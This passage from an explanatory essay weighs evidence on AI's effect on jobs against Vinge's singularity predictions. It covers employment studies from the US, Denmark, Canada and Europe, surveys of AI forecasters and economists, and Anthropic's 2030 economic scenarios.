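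This test can detect an upheaval but would miss the smaller change that Brynjolfsson and his coauthors describe. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up about 7.4% of employment in the payroll sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations, so these young, exposed workers were about 4.2% of all workers. A 19% gap in a group that small amounts to less than 1% of total employment, so both studies can be right.

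For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers about their use of AI chatbots in late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, then compared changes among workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with changes among those that had not. AI saved its users about 3% of their time but had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%.

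The Danish records limit the possible effect much more tightly than the American surveys can, and they are good evidence that chatbots did little to the pay or hours of the people who used them. They are weaker evidence about people whom companies decided not to hire. The records also end in 2024, before AI agents could do tasks that take a programmer a day, and Danish employers may adjust differently from American ones.

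Statistics Canada compared hiring over a longer period, using labor force surveys from 2006 to August 2026, and likewise found no broad evidence of an AI effect. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), hiring rates in the monthly survey for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs where AI was most likely to replace people. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the payroll study.

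The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell further, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so companies may have stopped overhiring. The study's main weakness is its wide age range, which combines teenagers in summer jobs with new graduates. If people aged 22 to 25 accounted for 30% of hires in this group, a 20% drop in their hiring would lower the group's rate by only 6%.

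European data on job advertisements suggest a larger effect that isn't confined to the young. The credit insurer Coface and a French research group, the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs, compared vacancies in more and less exposed occupations within the same sector. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that for every 10 percentage points of additional exposure, vacancies had grown 12.4% less in France, 10.8% less in Germany and 10.2% less in Sweden since ChatGPT's release. In France, vacancies for people with more than four years' experience were affected about as much as entry-level ones.

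Vacancies can fall by a much larger percentage than employment. If a company with 1,000 employees loses 100 a year and replaces them all, it advertises 100 jobs. If it decides to shrink by 1%, it advertises only 90, so its vacancies fall by 10%.

This may explain why Goldman Sachs found that employment in the United States, Canada and France grew by only 0.1 percentage points less a year in an occupation with 10% more exposure. Vacancies should also respond earlier, because companies can stop advertising jobs long before their workforce shrinks noticeably. But the French result conflicts with the idea that experience protects workers, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

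Together, the studies rule out large job losses across the rich economies up to 2026. They do not rule out a modest effect on hiring in exposed office jobs, with young Americans probably the most affected. Estimates of its size depend heavily on the data and on whether economists adjust for education.

### What the data can show about Vinge's prediction

In November 2026 the United States had an unemployment rate of 4% and more job openings than job seekers, so it did not have the lasting unemployment that Vinge expected on the way to the singularity. At most, the hiring data show the process he described beginning in a small part of the workforce.

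The pattern also fits only part of Vinge's prediction. If AI mainly replaces beginners in skilled occupations, valuable work does shift toward more experienced people. But workers over 25 made up more than 90% of the payroll sample, so they are hardly an elite. They could eventually become one if companies stopped training replacements.

A cut in graduate hiring would take a long time to show in total employment. Suppose a profession hires 1,000 graduates a year and each works for 40 years, so it has 40,000 members. If it permanently cuts hiring to 800 a year, it will still have 39,000 members after five years, only 2.5% fewer. The full drop of 20% takes 40 years. Data on first jobs can therefore show a change decades before the size of the profession does, if the lower hiring continues.

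But these data can't show what better machines would do. The payroll study measures how employers responded to the AI they had by mid-2026, which most of them had barely begun to use. In the valuation report example, even perfect employment records would have given no warning before AI took over the last task.

Nearly all these studies look for AI's effect by comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones, and a broader advance could even make that comparison less informative. If robots did the work of home health aides and mechanics as cheaply as software does the work of translators, employment might fall at the same rate in both groups, and the gap between them would stop growing. Economists would then have to rely on total employment, labor force participation and wages, which also depend on many other things, so clear evidence would take longer to emerge.

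## How the forecasts have fared, and what forecasters now expect

Data on current jobs can't show what better machines would do, so we have to rely on forecasts. Most early forecasts of intelligent machines were too early, but in the past few years forecasters have more often underestimated progress.

### Scoring the old predictions

In a 1965 passage that Vinge quotes, I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Good claimed only better than even odds, so the miss doesn't prove that his judgment was unreasonable, but computers in 2000 were still far from ultraintelligent. The best ones could beat the world chess champion but couldn't hold a conversation.

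Simon's forecast of the same year failed more clearly. He expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years, and four decades after that deadline they still can't reliably clean a hotel room. His economic forecast, that people would keep finding jobs, has held up well. But he expected it to hold even with machines that could do any human work, and so far it has only been tested under the much easier condition of less capable machines.

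Kurzweil expected AI to reach human level by 2029 and the singularity to come around 2045, the date that Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* gives. Neither deadline has passed. Nordhaus concluded that the economic singularity was not near, and so far he has been right, since American growth has stayed far below his threshold of 20% a year. But he never defined "near", and his trends pointed to about 2100, so only explosive growth within the next decade or two would clearly prove him wrong.

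In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge was right that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before 2005, and his window has four years left. AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but in November 2026 no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task, so superhuman intelligence has not arrived.

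In the abstract of his paper, Vinge set an earlier deadline, predicting that the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. That period ended in March 2023. The prediction seems to have failed, unless the chips and training methods of 2023 turn out to have been enough to create such an intelligence.

Vinge predicted that the change would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution, which cannot be judged until superhuman machines exist. But his later suggestion that a takeoff might come without obvious precursors already looks wrong. A takeoff that began tomorrow would follow years of precursors, including companies measuring how much AI speeds up their own research.

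Vinge's prediction that productive work would belong to a shrinking elite has fared badly so far. The top 1% of American earners increased their share of wages before 2000 and then roughly held it for two decades, while computers improved enormously. The recent fall in hiring of young office workers fits his prediction better, but it is small and economists dispute the cause. Vinge said only that the change would come as the singularity approached, so he could still be right if valuable work becomes concentrated later.

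"True technological unemployment" has not come either, with American unemployment at 4%. Vinge's forecast could still come true, but he expected this unemployment to be a symptom of the approaching singularity, so it has very little time left to appear if superhuman machines are to arrive by 2030, as he predicted. His 2012 suggestion that online groups might replace the ordinary office job by the late 2010s did not come true.

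### Why recent forecasts were often too cautious

The most striking recent forecasting error was in mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed AI researchers in the fall of 2023 about when various tasks would become feasible for AI. The combined forecast gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem within 27. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, three years after the survey.

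Researchers had not always been too cautious. In 2023, they gave later dates for 15 of the 18 milestones they had also forecast in 2016. Some of their long forecasts from 2023 may yet prove right, such as 17 years until AI can physically wire a new house.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, even though superforecasters have an excellent record at predicting world events. AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers would have done pretty well if they had taken the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months.

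AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, for 2025, the median participant in its survey was about right on benchmarks, underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. These participants expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030, but they are not typical. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who worry about AI's consequences.

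Superforecasters now seem less cautious than experts. In spring 2026, panelists estimated when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median estimates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

These scores measure what AI can do, so they don't show that people have underestimated its effect on jobs. A prediction in 2023 that AI would quickly cause mass unemployment would have been wrong.

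### Why researchers gave two dates for full automation

The research group AI Impacts has four times run the survey that Grace leads. One group of researchers estimates when machines will be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and another estimates when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

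| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The difference is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and her coauthors say they don't know the reason for it. Each researcher was randomly assigned one of the questions, so none of them necessarily contradicted themselves, but the two groups should have had similar opinions.

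*High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay by a former AI Impacts employee, goes through the possible explanations. The writer's best guess is that it has something to do with how researchers interpret the word "task". They may, for example, take it to mean something narrow and well specified. A doctor's job also includes responsibilities that nobody has written down, so a machine might manage every task on a list and still be unable to replace the doctor. Or researchers may think of tasks as mental and of occupations as partly physical. Some may also have thought about when companies would actually replace people, despite the instruction.

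The preceding questions probably affected the forecasts too. Before giving a date for all tasks, many researchers had considered a few specific ones, such as folding laundry, and expected machines to be able to do most of them within ten years. Those who gave a date for all occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, then tried to name one of the last jobs that machines would take. The most common category they named was computer and mathematical work, their own field. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate are likely to give a later date.

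The later dates are also partly a product of curve fitting. Half the researchers gave probabilities for fixed times, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. If someone gives a 20% chance at 50 years, the date for a 50% chance has to be extrapolated from a fitted curve. The method also assumes that full automation is certain to happen eventually. The question format made a large difference even for all tasks. In 2023, researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

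So neither date deserves much trust as a forecast of when work will end. The question about occupations is more relevant to workers, but its answers are less reliable. The sample is unusually good for this kind of survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues in 2023, kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly worried people, and heard back from 15%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the latest round, from December 2024, had 1,580 usable responses and a 10% response rate. That round probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less, and its data were more than 18 months old when they came out.

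Other methods give earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that prediction markets and models based on the growth of computing power now center on the 2030s for AGI, though they define AGI differently.

In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of being able to do every task, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Researchers therefore generally expect a soft takeoff, in Vinge's terms, rather than a transition that takes hours.

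### What economists expect

Economists are much calmer about the consequences. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Only about 3% of the invited economists and AI experts finished it.

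Participants considered three scenarios for AI ability by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

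Yet the median economist expected the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Even in the rapid scenario, the median forecast for the late 2040s was 3.5%, which was ordinary in the 1950s and 1960s. AI experts expected 5.3%. Economists also thought rapid progress would lower labor force participation to 55% by 2050, from about 62% today. AI would cause roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million lost jobs, and an aging population would cause most of the rest.

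Such a small addition to growth is hard to explain if machines surpass people at most work. The economists most often argued that technologies such as electricity took decades to spread. They also mentioned shortages of chips and energy, trade wars and an aging workforce. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth by 2030, but a less convincing one for 2050, when such machines would have existed for twenty years.

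The medians also don't show how uncertain the economists were. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges for the rapid scenario, the resulting forecast gave a one in ten chance of growth above 8.4% in the late 2040s, and about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labor force by 2050. Many economists therefore consider something like Vinge's prediction a serious possibility, though they don't expect it.

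### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, economists at Anthropic published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which uses a model to show what someone would have to believe about AI to expect a large effect on jobs by 2030. The model divides workers into two groups. About 62% do cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, and only this work is exposed to AI. Everyone else, from electricians to cooks, is affected indirectly.

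The user of the model chooses how much work AI can do, how often people use it for that work, how much it raises productivity there, and whether it replaces workers or helps them. Further inputs set how many new tasks appear and how hard it is for displaced workers to change occupation. The economists chose three sets of values:

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | | |
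| Share of tasks AI can do | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks people use it for | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | | |
| Output compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
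| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive workers' wage | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, companies cut cognitive jobs faster than the rest of the economy can absorb the people who held them. Total labor income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, because other workers gain about as much as cognitive workers lose. Capital owners receive nearly all the added output, and their income is 81% higher.

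The scenarios are not predictions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. The 12% unemployment rate also depends heavily on how quickly cognitive workers' pay adjusts, because a faster fall in pay would leave fewer people unemployed. They assume that half the gap between the actual wage and the wage that would balance supply and demand closes each year, but they acknowledge that there is no agreed value for this rate. If pay adjusted immediately, it would end up 42% lower than without AI, and overall unemployment would be only 3.1%. If it adjusted very slowly, unemployment would reach 15.2%.

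The average wage depends just as much on how easily companies can add capital, the condition behind Simon's optimistic result. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7% higher than without AI. If capital were much harder to expand, the average wage would be 9.2% lower. If companies could get as much capital as they wanted at the usual return, it would be 30% higher.

The model's most important omission is robots. Electricians and construction workers do well in the extreme scenario because machines can't do their work and demand for it grows as the economy gets richer. Highly capable robots could do that work, which would leave displaced office workers with far fewer jobs to move into. The model also leaves out recessions, including any that would follow if unemployed people stopped spending. Because of these omissions, the extreme scenario could be worse for workers than the model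 predicts.

The model could also understate growth, because it includes only a small effect of AI on research and so can't produce an intelligence explosion. Yet Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Some of the outside economists who reviewed the model thought that scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show.

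Of the three scenarios, only the extreme one is consistent with a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Karger and colleagues cite. He suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, a period that has not yet ended.

Ordinary Americans' expectations are closer to the middle scenario. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026 and entered each complete set of answers into the model. The median result was output 8.6% higher than it would be without AI and unemployment of 4.6%.

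The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so low unemployment next year would not rule out the extreme one. The scenarios' inputs may be more informative than unemployment. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek said the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves and spreads, and how much it raises productivity.

### Why informed people still disagree

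Dwarkesh Patel has moved furthest toward an early date. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. That progress was a surprise, as the 2023 survey shows, but few jobs offer answers that a computer can check so easily.

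The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Part of the ten-year gap between the two men's forecasts may exist because they are predicting different events. Full automation presumably includes plumbing and nursing, while a machine could match the best experts without being able to fix a pipe. Erdil still thinks the effects could be enormous. Karger and colleagues report that in 2024 he and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor.

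In 2024, Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity very little, because he thought most of the tasks it could affect were of low value or hard to automate reliably. Yet his worst case in October 2026 was a tripling of American unemployment. NDTV Profit reports that this case assumes companies and policymakers do nothing, and that he was worried about how many sectors AI was changing at once.

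AI can also displace many workers without making the economy much more productive. Korinek and colleagues calculate a case in which AI has the abilities of the substantial scenario, but it mostly replaces people and creates no new tasks for them, and capital expands slowly. In this case, output in 2030 is 7.2% higher than without AI, but workers as a group lose income equal to 4.3% of output. Acemoglu can therefore expect small productivity gains and still fear large losses for workers without contradicting himself.

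Different assumptions about adoption can produce very different forecasts even when people agree about what AI can do. Suppose two economists expect AI to be capable of half of all tasks by 2030. One thinks people will use it for a fifth of those tasks and become 35% more productive at them. The other thinks people will use it for three fifths and become more than twice as productive. In Anthropic's model, productivity rises about eight times as much under the second economist's assumptions.

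Survey evidence is mixed on whether people disagree more about what AI will be able to do or about how it will affect the economy. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Americans with Anthropic's staff. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. That suggests the groups differ mainly over what AI will be able to do.

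Karger and colleagues found the reverse among experts. Disagreement about how the same AI would affect the economy explained more of the spread in their long-run forecasts than disagreement about the pace of progress did. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic's staff are unusually far from the public in what they expect AI to do, while most of the disagreement in the study of experts was between people in the same profession.

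In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released a four-sentence statement, "We Must Act Now". ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. The signatories wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could bring large-scale job displacement as well as major gains in living standards. They called for incentives and institutions that would steer AI toward complementing people. The statement contains no probabilities, so people could agree on the need for governments to prepare whether they put the chance of mass displacement at 10% or 90%.
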